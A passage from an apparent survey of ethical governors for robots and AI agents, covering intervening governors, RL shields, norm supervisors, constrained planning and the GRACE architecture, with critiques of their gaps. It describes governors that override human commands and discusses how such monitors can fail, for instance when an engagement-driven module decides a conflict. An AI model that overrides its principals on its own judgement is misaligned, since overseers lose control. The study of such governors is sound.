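If a rule makes an action obligatory, a governor can insert that action into the plan. Suppose a rule requires a care robot to report any fall, and the robot finds a resident on the floor while taking a tray to the kitchen. Its remaining steps, delivering the tray and recharging, break no prohibition, so a governor that can only veto actions would let it continue. A governor that can also insert actions would add "call a nurse" before the next step.

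Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, studied how software agents can adapt to social norms in general. An agent may join a group whose norms its designers did not know about, so the norms have to be explicit rules, separate from the agent's own program. The framework does not use a deontic logic. It uses linear temporal logic, which describes how behaviour should unfold over time. In this notation, the rule about falls could be:

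□(fall → ◇call)

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so the formula requires a call to follow every fall.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues explain that under a weak form of compliance, an agent may abort its execution to avoid violating a norm. This works for prohibitions, because a robot that has stopped will never enter a forbidden room. If the robot is obliged to call a nurse, however, stopping means it never will. Yet it has not definitely broken the rule at any particular moment, since it could still call later. A stronger form of compliance judges the agent's behaviour over an infinite run, and the stopped robot fails by that standard.

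Van Riemsdijk and colleagues showed that some agents cannot strongly comply with some sets of norms. For instance, a robot could not obey both the rule about falls and a rule against ever contacting anyone about a resident's health.

A governor also needs more than a formula to insert an action. The formula above has no deadline, so a call the following month would satisfy it. A useful rule would set a deadline, and the governor would need to know how long a call takes, whether the robot can make one from where it is, and whether the rest of the plan still works afterwards.

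In *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (2013), the same four researchers left agents free to choose whether to comply with a norm. Agents lose this choice when a governor inserts the action.

### Intervening between two people

Obligations can also apply to the people around a robot. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) adapts the military governor for a robot that attends therapy sessions for people with Parkinson's disease. Patients can lose control of their facial muscles, and their blank expressions make it hard for caregivers to tell what they are feeling. This can lead to stigma and worse care.

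The governor watches for behaviour that threatens the patient's or the caregiver's dignity, and the robot acts only when a rule applies. Dennis and Fisher point out that this governor monitors the interaction between two people instead of an underlying autonomous system.

The original military governor had only one positive response, permission to fire. A mediator needs different responses to different problems, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules, and gave each rule an extra field for the response it triggers. They based the rules on therapy manuals and medical literature:

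| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient is louder than their usual volume by a set margin, for longer than a set time | Ask if the patient is upset, or suggest calming down |
| No foul language | The number of offensive words passes a limit | Same as for yelling |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from sounds of agreement such as "uh-huh" | Same as for yelling |
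| No withdrawing | The patient stays quiet for longer than a set time | Ask how the patient feels, ask for an answer or tell a joke |
| Stay until the end | A pressure sensor finds the patient's seat empty for longer than a set time | Ask the patient to come back, or point to the therapy area |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a stored risk to the patient or caregiver | Say that it is unsafe and ask them to stop |

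The first four are prohibitions and the last two are obligations. The stored risks come from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions.

If several rules apply at once, the governor ranks them in an order of priority set by an expert and breaks ties at random. It then picks one remark and one gesture at random from the set for the highest-priority rule. It can add gestures for the other rules if they use different parts of the robot's body. For example, if a patient swears during a dangerous exercise, the robot would ask both people to stop, and might add a calming gesture with a free hand. The governor also records which interventions failed so that the robot does not repeat them.

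The "usual volume" in the rule against yelling is the patient's average over the first few minutes. If the patient arrives angry, this average will be too high, and the governor may miss shouting later. A patient with a weak voice could trigger the rule against withdrawing even while still taking part.

Only the safety rule can respond to a problem on the caregiver's side. The rule against yelling would not apply if the caregiver yelled at the patient, because it uses only the patient's voice. This is a serious gap, since the project began with the concern that caregivers misread patients. Arkin gave a more even-handed description in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017). His examples included a patient and caregiver yelling at each other and either of them starting to leave.

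### How Shim and Arkin evaluated the mediator

A specialist in occupational therapy for Parkinson's patients reviewed the first set of rules. She or he wanted safety to have priority over every other rule and the patient's diagnosis to play a larger part, and warned that the robot's remarks, though taken from therapy manuals, should not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and remarks in response. One revised remark to a quiet patient is "Could you please answer those questions?", which a patient could still hear as a reproach.

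The group later put the governor on a humanoid robot. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's page about the project, the group simulated several situations and confirmed that the robot intervened at the right time and in the right way. They then showed videos of the interventions to people aged 60 or older and asked them in interviews whether the robot's responses were appropriate. They used the answers to find ways to improve the rules and the robot's behaviour.

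Such interviews can identify remarks that older people find rude or patronising, but they cannot show whether a remark would calm an angry patient, or how it feels to receive one in front of a caregiver. Arkin told Weng in February 2017 that the group had not yet tested the governor with Parkinson's patients, but hoped to do so in the final year of the grant.

The robot could also intervene more gently, through body language. A version of Arkin's ethical adaptor, which had tracked guilt in the military robot, estimated the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy. If the patient seemed ashamed and the caregiver did not respond with enough empathy, the robot would use body language to draw attention to this. The governor would make the robot speak only in more extreme situations, which makes sense because a mistaken reprimand would do more harm than a mistaken gesture.

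### Demanding more options

Prepared remarks suit a therapy session because the same few problems recur, but a robot that has to keep someone away from a hazard must choose a movement based on where everyone is at that moment. Using a grid of moves, as the first consequence engine did, would be impractical in most settings. If the controller is rewritten to list ethical options, it is no longer separate from the governor.

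*On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave the governor its own planner. The paper extended the Nao version of the consequence engine from Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016). The planner runs only when every option from the robot's ordinary controller would leave a person too close to danger. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2018, while this work was under way, that it would be the first concrete implementation of proactivity in such systems.

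The ordinary controller has three levels. The top level sets a goal, such as fetching a drink from the fridge. The middle level divides the goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening the door, and the lowest level turns each task into motor actions. The governor sits between the middle and lowest levels, so it can reject or replace a task before the robot carries it out.

In the experiments, one Nao robot had the governor and another stood in for a human. Their arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. Suppose the ethical robot wants to reach B while the proxy human walks towards A. One cycle of the governor goes as follows:

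1. The controller proposes two tasks, walking to A and walking to B.
2. The simulation module predicts what would happen under each task. It assumes that the proxy human will walk in a straight line to the object nearest its direction of travel, and that it does not know A is dangerous.
3. The ethical decision module, which is a BDI agent, finds that the proxy human would come too close to A under both tasks. It adds the belief that the robot needs new options, and this triggers the planner.
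4. The planner generates three points on the proxy human's predicted path. The first is the earliest point where the robot could arrive in time to intercept it, and the other two are further along at equal intervals.
5. The simulation module predicts the outcome of walking to each of these points.
6. The ethical decision module compares all five tasks and sends the best one to the lowest level of the controller.

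The ethical black box logs what each module does throughout the cycle. The governor repeats the whole process about once a second.

The planner supplies only three points so that the governor can respond quickly. If all three also leave the human too close to danger, the governor does not search again but picks the task that leaves the human furthest from danger.

### How the governor compares the tasks

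Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's Three Laws as the ethical code because the laws are simple and familiar, not because the researchers considered them adequate. The decision module compares tasks first by the human's safety, then by obedience to any human command, and then by the robot's own safety.

Each comparison has a threshold. For human safety, let d(a) be the distance in metres that task a leaves between the human and danger. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, task a is better than task b if:

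d(a) > d(b) and d(b) < 1.5

Suppose three tasks leave the human 0.8, 1.6 and 2 metres from danger. The last two beat the first but tie with each other because both are safe enough, so the module compares them by the next law. The thresholds allow such ties, as the coarse scores did in the first consequence engine.

The thresholds also affect how often the planner runs. With a higher threshold for human safety, the governor would treat more situations as dangerous and interrupt the robot's work more often. Bremner and colleagues preferred explicit thresholds and rules to the earlier architecture's single combined score because they are easier to inspect. The rules also made it possible to formally verify the decision module.

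### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Bremner and colleagues' version stores the positions of the robots, the tasks the governor considered and the measurements for each one. It also stores the decision module's beliefs, the rules it used and the results of its comparisons. Every entry has a time stamp.

This record is especially useful for a proactive governor, because the robot may do something nobody asked for. If the ethical robot ignored an order and walked in front of someone, an investigator could look up the robot's prediction that this person was heading for A. The log would not show whether the person intended to go there, so the investigator would need other evidence to tell a rescue from a false alarm.

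Bremner and colleagues argued that outsiders should be able to examine such records. They noted that some partly autonomous cars already had data recorders, but that manufacturers let only their own experts see the data.

### The experiments with Nao robots

Bremner and colleagues ran five experiments. They varied where each robot was heading and whether the ethical robot's objective was its own or a command from the proxy human:

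| Experiment | Proxy human | Ethical robot's objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, its own goal | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, by command | Went to A |
| Rescue | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the proxy, then went to B |
| Rescue against an order | Walked towards A | A, by command | Intercepted the proxy, then went to A |
| Rescue with extra rules | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the proxy closer to A, then went to B |

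In the first four experiments, either robot counted as in danger if it was within 1 metre of A, but the threshold was 1.5 metres to allow for errors in the simulation. In the last experiment, Bremner and colleagues reduced these distances to 0.5 and 1 metre so that the extra rules could take effect in the small arena.

In the third experiment, the planner's proposals mattered because neither of the controller's tasks would have kept the proxy human away from A. Of the planner's three points, the furthest along the path was too close to A. The governor chose the earlier of the other two because it kept the ethical robot further from danger, though still closer to it than the robot's own safety threshold allowed. The proxy human stopped when the ethical robot came within half a metre.

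The simulated movement times were inaccurate, so the ethical robot did not reach the path exactly as planned and approached the proxy human from the side. It kept recalculating the meeting point and still arrived in time.

The extra rules in the last experiment dealt with this problem. If the human was far from danger, the governor favored a point where the robot could wait longer before the human arrived. If the human was already close to danger, it favored a shorter walk, because every step carried some risk of the Nao falling. The human was far from danger in this test, so the robot chose a later point and stood in the human's path. The extra time made the interception less sensitive to errors, but it also let the proxy human get closer to A.

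Each result came from a single run, which Bremner and colleagues described as representative of several with the same settings. The experiments show that the modules work together and that the robot follows the intended order of priorities, but they do not give a success rate.

Conditions also favoured the robot. Four cameras tracked every position 30 times a second, and the researchers had labelled the dangerous object in advance. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres per second, twice as fast as the proxy human. People normally walk at more than a metre per second, so a robot this slow would rarely get ahead of them, and they might walk around it if it did.

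Bremner and colleagues acknowledged that the planner's method is specific to this task. Points on a person's path are useful if the person is about to walk into a hazard, but not if they are choking or have taken the wrong tablet. The researchers suggested using machine learning to sample a wider range of plans. This would usually need one overall score to guide the search, so the designers would again have to decide how much each value counts, which the separate comparisons had made unnecessary.

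### When the governor's own action does harm

An unnecessary veto can do harm, for example by stopping a robot from delivering urgent medicine. When a robot intervenes unnecessarily, it can create a new danger. If it wrongly predicts that someone is heading for a hazard, it may step in front of them and trip them.

Even a fairly accurate governor could intervene too often if real danger is rare. Suppose one walk in a hundred leads to danger, and the governor detects every dangerous walk but raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe ones. In 100 walks, it would make one useful interception and about five unnecessary ones. People might then learn to push past the robot, even when the danger is real.

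Bremner and colleagues' design gives some protection against bad proposals because its planner's tasks go through the same simulation and comparison as the controller's. These checks do not catch an error in the simulation. If the robot has wrongly predicted where a person is going, it will rely on that prediction both when it requests new tasks and when it approves one.

Shim and Arkin's governor has fewer safeguards. It selects from remarks that its designers wrote in advance and checks for conflicts between the robot's movements, but it does not predict how the patient will react. Its memory of failed interventions helps only after the robot has said the wrong thing. Shim and Arkin also did not specify when the robot should stop intervening and leave the two people alone.

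Despite both risks, a governor may need to do more than block actions. Bremner and colleagues argued that ethical reasoning has to be proactive because inaction can also allow harm, and a veto could not have kept the proxy human away from A. The case for acting depends on what is at stake. Stepping in front of someone to prevent a serious fall may be worth several false alarms, but an awkward silence in a therapy session rarely justifies a reprimand.

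The rule about staying until the end is harder to defend. A patient may have a good reason to leave, such as pain or a caregiver's rudeness, but the governor treats any long absence as a violation. The patient can refuse the robot's request to return, but the request still puts pressure on someone whose dignity the robot is supposed to protect. Asking why the patient left would be less intrusive and would give the robot information that the seat sensor cannot provide.

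A robot that intervenes between people also needs a clear role. Jenkins and Draper (2015) held 21 focus groups about care robots, with 123 participants. *Care monitoring companionship* considers whether such robots should police the behaviour of professional and family carers, and whether a robot is an extension of the healthcare staff or a companion to the older person. A companion might legitimately keep some information from the staff. By the same reasoning, a companion might support a patient's decision to end a session, whereas an extension of the staff would ask the patient to come back.

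### The knowledge needed to propose an action

A governor needs the location of a danger zone and the robot's destination to keep the robot out of the zone. To rescue someone else from it, Bremner and colleagues' governor also needed the person's likely destination, both robots' speeds, and a way to find points where they could meet. Any of these can be wrong, and most would have to change in a different setting.

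Slocombe and Dennis gave simplicity as a reason for keeping the governor separate. A governor with its own simulator and planner loses some of that simplicity, although its decision module can still be small. To address this, Bremner and colleagues left the ordinary controller unchanged and ran the planner only when necessary, so engineers can test the ethical parts separately.

In healthcare, much of this knowledge is about the patient. Shim and Arkin's robot listens to the whole session, monitors the patient's seat and consults their medical history. They promised to store the medical information securely, but the patient gives up some privacy even if the robot never intervenes.

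## Directing the system's deliberation

Bremner and colleagues' planner ran only after the ordinary controller failed to find a safe task. Other governors act earlier, determining what the system may or must consider before it chooses.

Much of this work is on reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy that selects an action in every state. Rewards train the agent to do its task well, but they do not guarantee that it will respect any particular limit.

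### The two positions of a shield

A shield is a module that keeps a learning agent within a formal specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, described two positions for it:

- A *preemptive* shield acts before the agent chooses. It removes the unsafe actions from the list, and the agent picks from the rest.
- A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent has chosen. It lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one.

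Their simplest example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and learns to save energy. Under the specification, the tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out.

If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres and nobody used any water, the tank could reach 100 litres before the three seconds ended. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. With the valve closed, the tank could lose 3 litres in the same time, so when the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

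To find such limits, the algorithm treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment, which may make any move that a rough model of it permits. The algorithm works out the set W of positions from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. In position g, after observation l, the shield allows these actions:

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here δ gives the next position. The shield removes an action only if it could lead to a violation that no later choice is guaranteed to prevent. Vetoing only actions that cause an immediate overflow would be too late, because opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment.

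Both kinds of shield can enforce the same specification. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-posed shield by taking one action from the list that a preemptive shield would return. But the shield's position affects what the agent learns. An agent behind a preemptive shield never tries an unsafe action. With a post-posed shield, the designers have to decide what reward to give an action that the shield replaced. They can punish it, or give it the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent may keep choosing it. The shield has to stay on after training either way.

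A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has already been trained, so it is easier to add to an existing system. However, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield performed better than agents given one only after training. An agent trained without a shield may learn an unsafe strategy, which a shield added later would disrupt more than a safe one.

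Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and the water tank. The shielded agents followed their specifications and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training.

These specifications covered physical safety, not ethics, and each required that something bad never happen. An obligation without a deadline, like the earlier rule about calling a nurse, does not fit this form, but a shield can enforce an obligation that has one. In the video game, for example, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out.

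### Filtering actions by norms

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put a module in the preemptive position and gave it norms instead of safety limits. Their agent had learned to play Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze and loses if it meets a ghost. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating ghosts.

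At each step, the supervisor does the following:

1. Translate the positions of the characters and the possible moves into logical statements.
2. Derive which moves the norms forbid. The norm against eating ghosts does not cover directions by itself, so additional rules connect the two. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it.
3. Pass the remaining moves to the policy, which picks the one with the highest expected reward.
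4. If every move violates a norm, pass on only the "lesser evil", the move or moves with the highest score.

The score for a move is:

score = norms complied with − norms violated

Neufeld and colleagues used a defeasible deontic logic, in which a norm holds unless a stronger one defeats it. They ran 100 games with each set of norms. The policy in these tests had learned to hunt scared ghosts, so any restraint came from the supervisor:

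| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts, avoid dangerous places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man's average score fell by about 292 points. The ghosts it had been eating were worth about 340 points per game, so obeying the norm did not otherwise make it play worse.

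The researchers identified the dangerous places in the last row from reports the supervisor saved each time Pac-Man violated a norm. There were four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. For instance, a scared ghost could trap it in a corner. Pac-Man could also eat a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move, and the norm did not apply because the ghost was not yet scared before the move. The researchers added a norm that kept Pac-Man out of these places when a ghost was near. This removed the last violation. Pac-Man also won seven fewer games, though some of that difference could be chance.

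The supervisor could not have found these traps itself, because it checks one move at a time. Alshiekh and colleagues' method for computing a shield would search for them in advance, if someone supplied a model of how the ghosts move.

The lesser-evil score also ignores how serious each violation is. Suppose a care robot must break either one norm against injuring a patient or two norms about politeness, and both actions comply with the same number of other norms. Injuring the patient would score higher. Ethan, the system for unmanned aircraft, avoided this by comparing the most serious violations first. When several moves tie for the highest score, Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor leaves the choice to the policy, so if Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts, he eats whichever one the policy selects.

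A practical advantage is that an engineer can change the norms without retraining the agent. The engineer can also change the logic, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) showed by rebuilding the supervisor around a different reasoning program. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also used the supervisor during training, so the agent could learn from its verdicts. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) found limits on the kinds of norms such training techniques could handle.

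In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) instead trained the agent to minimise penalties for violating norms. They report that this handles obligations with time limits and ones that arise only after a violation, such as a driver's duty to leave a note after hitting a parked car. An agent trained this way can take norms into account several steps ahead, but changing the norms may require more training because they affect what it learns.

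### Planning under a moral principle

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, call ethical governors "myopic" because they consider only the system's immediate reaction. That is true of the Pac-Man supervisor, but less so of Winfield's consequence engine, which looks ten seconds ahead, and not of a shield that plans for every future position. Their own method chooses a whole policy at once:

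maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is the value of policy π for the task. The moral principle ρ is a test that a policy either passes or fails. The solver searches for the best policy among those that pass, so it excludes any policy that violates the principle, however high its value for the task.

Svegliato and colleagues wrote three such principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory, and tried them on a simulated self-driving car that had to cross a city:

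- *Divine command theory:* the policy must never have any chance of entering a forbidden state, such as driving above the speed limit.
- *Prima facie duties:* each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance. The car's duties were to drive carefully and not to hold up traffic by driving slowly on a quiet road.
- *Virtue ethics:* the car may do only what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

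They also defined a "price of morality", the largest loss in value, over all the states the system could be in, that results from obeying the principle:

ψ = max over s of |V_ρ(s) − V*(s)|

V_ρ is the value of the best policy that passes the test, and V* is the value of the best policy without it. Since the car's reward depended on travel time, the price is roughly the extra time that the principle costs. The table gives it as a percentage for three trips:

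| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Never speed, and drive slowly among many pedestrians | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, low tolerance | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, high tolerance | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

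Copying cautious drivers added exactly as much travel time as following the stricter list of forbidden states. The cautious drivers drove at normal speed on quiet roads and slowly on busy ones, which is also the fastest way to drive without entering a forbidden state. The two principles come from very different theories, but the details the designers chose made them equivalent here.

This measure covers only the loss in task performance. On the second trip, also avoiding highways and crowded places raised the loss from 22.4% to 94.4%, but these figures do not show whether this prevented any accidents. A developer can use the measure to compare two principles that protect people equally well, or to notice that a principle makes the system almost useless, but needs other evidence to decide whether a principle is worth the loss.

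The method's designers write the moral principle separately from the task, and the solver then combines the two into a single policy. No separate module monitors the car while it drives. The solver needs a model of the whole problem, including the probability of each outcome. If no policy can satisfy the principle, the method returns no policy, whereas the Pac-Man supervisor would look for the lesser evil.

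Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether writing the principle separately helps developers. Seven experts in planning and robotics each tried to make the car follow the same moral requirements in two ways, by changing its reward and by filling in the duties framework. Every policy made with the framework was optimal and met the requirements, while most of those made by changing the reward either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The task took an average of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 minutes with rewards. The sample was small, and the framework suited these requirements well because they included a limit on the expected number of violations.

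### The argument against a single policy

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, designed a governor that keeps moral reasoning separate while the system runs. GRACE is short for "Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment". Their case for it starts from the usual design of an AI agent, which they describe in two steps:

b_t = u(b_{t−1}, o_t)

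a_t = π(b_t)

At time t, the agent uses its new observation o to update its internal state b. The policy π then turns this state into an action a. If designers want such an agent to protect people's privacy, they have to build that into π together with everything else that π does. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem, and they argue that it causes four kinds of trouble:

- Nobody can see the grounds for a decision, especially if π is a neural network.
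- Moral limits that exist only implicitly in π tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.
- People affected by a decision have no particular part of the system to challenge or correct.
- Inspectors have to test the entire policy, because they cannot examine its moral part alone.

Jahn and colleagues also have a philosophical reason. They doubt that one procedure can straightforwardly answer three different questions: what an agent ought to do to reach its goal, what it ought to do morally and what it ought to do legally.

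The user study supports part of this argument, since the experts made fewer mistakes when they stated the moral requirements separately, but the result was still a single policy. A developer can read its moral principle, challenge it, change it and run the solver again. Flattening is therefore a problem with how designers specify an agent. If they have a model that a solver can use, they can avoid flattening without dividing the agent while it runs. Nobody has such a model of a conversation with a patient, so the case for separate modules is stronger there.

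### Reasons with priorities

GRACE uses normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action and can be outweighed by other reasons. Its logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. A *reason theory* in GRACE consists of the kinds of fact that matter, default rules that connect each kind of fact to a kind of action, and an order of priority among the rules, which may be incomplete. When a stronger reason outweighs a weaker one, the weaker one stays in the theory and can still determine what to do in a later case.

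Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a forerunner that uses reinforcement learning. In her example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It has a reason not to push past anyone on the bridge and a reason to attempt a rescue if someone is in the water. These reasons conflict if the robot can reach the drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge, and a priority between them then determines which one it follows. A shield can keep the robot from pushing people, but the robot has to learn how to carry out a rescue, so Dargasz's design uses different techniques for the two duties.

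Dargasz suggests that if a robot had learned to put rescue first and pushed a person off the bridge for that reason, it would arguably be reasoning soundly, which would make its action morally justifiable. Many people would disagree, since the robot puts someone who was safe in mortal danger. The strength of the justification depends on how good the learned priority is. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) likewise claim in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that such an agent's actions are morally justified only if it learns good reasons.

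### Three modules and an advisor

Moral reasons apply to general kinds of action, such as protecting someone's data, but a program acts in small steps, such as dialling a number. Jahn and colleagues call the general kinds *macro action types*, or action types for short. A step accords with an action type if it leads to behaviour of that type. GRACE replaces the single policy with three modules:

Φ_perm = MM(o_t)

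a_prop = DMM(Φ_perm, o_t)

a_t = Guard(a_prop, Φ_perm, o_t)

The *moral module* (MM) applies the reason theory to the current observation and produces Φ_perm, the set of permitted action types. The *decision-making module* (DMM), which contains the original agent, receives this set and proposes a step, a_prop, that should serve its task and fit a permitted type. The *guard* checks the proposal. If the step passes, it becomes the final action a_t; otherwise the guard blocks it and may prompt the DMM to decide again or propose an alternative. Each module also keeps an internal state.

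GRACE therefore governs both before and after the choice, like a preemptive shield followed by a post-posed one. But while a preemptive shield only shortens a list of actions, GRACE's moral module can also require something positive, such as reporting a danger, and leave the DMM to work out how to do it. If the module required a rescue, a delivery robot that had never considered one would have to start planning it.

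The *moral advisor* is outside the system and has the final say on its reasons. It could be a person, a committee of experts or some other authority. When the system does something impermissible, the advisor returns the action the system took, the type of action it should have taken, and the reason. The moral module then checks whether the expected type was in the set it had sent. If it was missing, the module revises its reason theory. If it was there, another module made the mistake, and the moral module passes the feedback on.

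### The therapy example

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary therapy assistant, TherapAI, that uses a language model. They stress that they do not endorse a hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. It starts with the first two of these reasons and learns the third:

| Reason | Fact | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Data | X is privacy-sensitive information | Protect X |
| Wish | The patient has explicitly expressed wish X | Follow X |
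| Harm | Harm X is foreseeable | Report X |

At first there is one priority:

data < wish

This means the wish outweighs data protection when the two conflict, for example if a patient asks the assistant to give their address to a relative.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals the patient's location, which is sensitive, so the data reason applies. The patient has not asked for anything, and the theory does not yet contain the harm reason. The moral module therefore permits one action type:

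Φ_perm = {protect the location}

An effective call for help would have to disclose the location, so the DMM does nothing. The guard allows this because doing nothing protects the location. The patient is left alone in the park even though all three modules have worked as designed.

The advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. Since reporting was not in the permitted set, the moral module adds the harm reason to its theory. It also ranks the new reason above every reason that applied in the criticised case. Only the data reason did, so the priorities are now:

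data < wish

data < harm

Next, a patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three reasons apply. Reporting the danger conflicts with protecting the location, and the harm reason wins. It also conflicts with the patient's wish, but the theory does not rank these two reasons. The moral module keeps both options:

Φ_perm = {follow the wish not to intervene, report the danger}

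The DMM now makes the choice. Jahn and colleagues suggest that it might consider its own objective, how likely the patient is to come to harm, and whether an intervention would succeed. In their example, it decides to call for help because this best fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy. The guard checks the call and might reject it if, for instance, the number is not an emergency number.

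### When the priorities are silent

Doing nothing also complies with the patient's wish that the assistant not intervene, so one added sentence from the patient makes permissible again the inaction that the advisor had just condemned. Whether the patient gets help then depends on the module that pursues the task. An assistant that aims for therapeutic benefit might call, but one trained by its operator to keep patients coming back might not, if patients tend to leave after an unwanted intervention.

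This reopens the problem that GRACE was meant to solve. When a patient's life conflicts with the patient's wishes, the decision comes from a module whose reasoning may be as hard to inspect as that of any single policy. Jahn and colleagues see this arrangement partly as a strength, because a neural network can estimate risks that a short list of reasons cannot express. That is a fair point about empirical questions such as how likely the patient is to act, which the DMM may be the best part of the system to estimate. But nothing in the design prevents the DMM from also setting how likely harm must be before it outweighs the patient's wish, which is a moral question.

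The advisor can fill the gap, but feedback alone may be slow because the advisor responds only to violations. If the DMM calls for help and the advisor approves, it gives no feedback, and the two reasons stay unranked. The assistant could then make the opposite choice with the next patient. It would learn the missing priority only after wrongly respecting such a wish, just as it learned the harm reason only after leaving someone without help. The advisor may also supply priorities directly, so a careful operator could ask for them in advance. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three reasons to 190 with 20, although the reasons in many pairs would never conflict and some rankings would follow from others.

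The Pac-Man supervisor also leaves such ties to the policy, which only has to choose which ghost to eat. An algorithm in Dargasz's thesis picks at random, which keeps the task from influencing the choice but would leave about half the patients in this example without help. A third option, better suited to the therapy assistant, is to refer unranked conflicts to the advisor and prescribe a cautious action, such as calling for help, until the advisor answers. GRACE could support this with little change because its moral module already identifies the conflict and the reasons involved, whereas a single policy might never reveal that there was a conflict.

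The separation therefore holds for every conflict that someone has ranked. It fails when the priorities do not settle a conflict and the task is allowed to settle it instead, though even then the moral module has already excluded any option not supported by an undefeated reason. A designer can prevent this failure with an explicit rule for ties, which the paper does not include.

By the paper's definition, the guard accepts a step if it accords with at least one permitted type. This works when the types are alternatives, as in the self-harm case, but not when they apply together. Suppose a patient mentions their address and asks the assistant not to talk about their family. The assistant has a duty to respect both and can do so, yet the guard would accept a reply that protects the address but discusses the family, because it accords with one permitted type. The moral module would have to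 specify for the guard which types are alternatives and which apply together.

The other problem is that protection of the location disappears from the set once the harm reason defeats it. If the DMM then follows the patient's wish and does not report the danger, there is no reason to disclose the location, but no permitted type protects it. The assistant could reveal it for an unrelated purpose, and the guard would have no grounds to block the disclosure.

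### Evidence about GRACE

The 2026 paper illustrates the design with the therapy example and leaves evaluation to later work. Jahn and colleagues were developing a full open-source version. They planned to measure how much GRACE slows an agent down and reduces its performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well the system can learn from real human overseers.

The paper also cites two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, to show that the approach is feasible, but it gives no figures for either. Dargasz's thesis had already reported promising first tests of the reinforcement-learning version in simulated bridge worlds, where the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them. A rule-based program acted as the moral judge, so the feedback was consistent, whereas a committee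 of people might disagree or give different reasons for similar cases.

Later tests would also have to examine how the moral module recognises the facts. In the therapy example, the patient states the harm plainly. A patient who writes only that they won't be a burden much longer may be in equal danger, but if the moral module does not classify this as foreseeable harm, the harm reason never applies. The guard would not catch the mistake, because it checks actions against the types the moral module has already permitted.

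## Governors for language-model agents

A language model can often recognize the danger in a patient's remark about not being a burden much longer, while a fixed list of keywords would probably miss it. Designers have started to use language models as governors, mostly for agents that are themselves language models. These agents act through tool calls, which are commands that make another program search files, send an email or place an order.

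### Rules in ordinary language

The Pac-Man supervisor needed extra rules to establish that moving north could count as eating a ghost. With a language model as governor, a designer can write "do not share a patient's address without permission" and leave the interpretation to the model. The model can also explain a veto in a sentence, which can guide the agent's next attempt.

Governors built on language models are less predictable. The models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same governor can give different verdicts on the same action.

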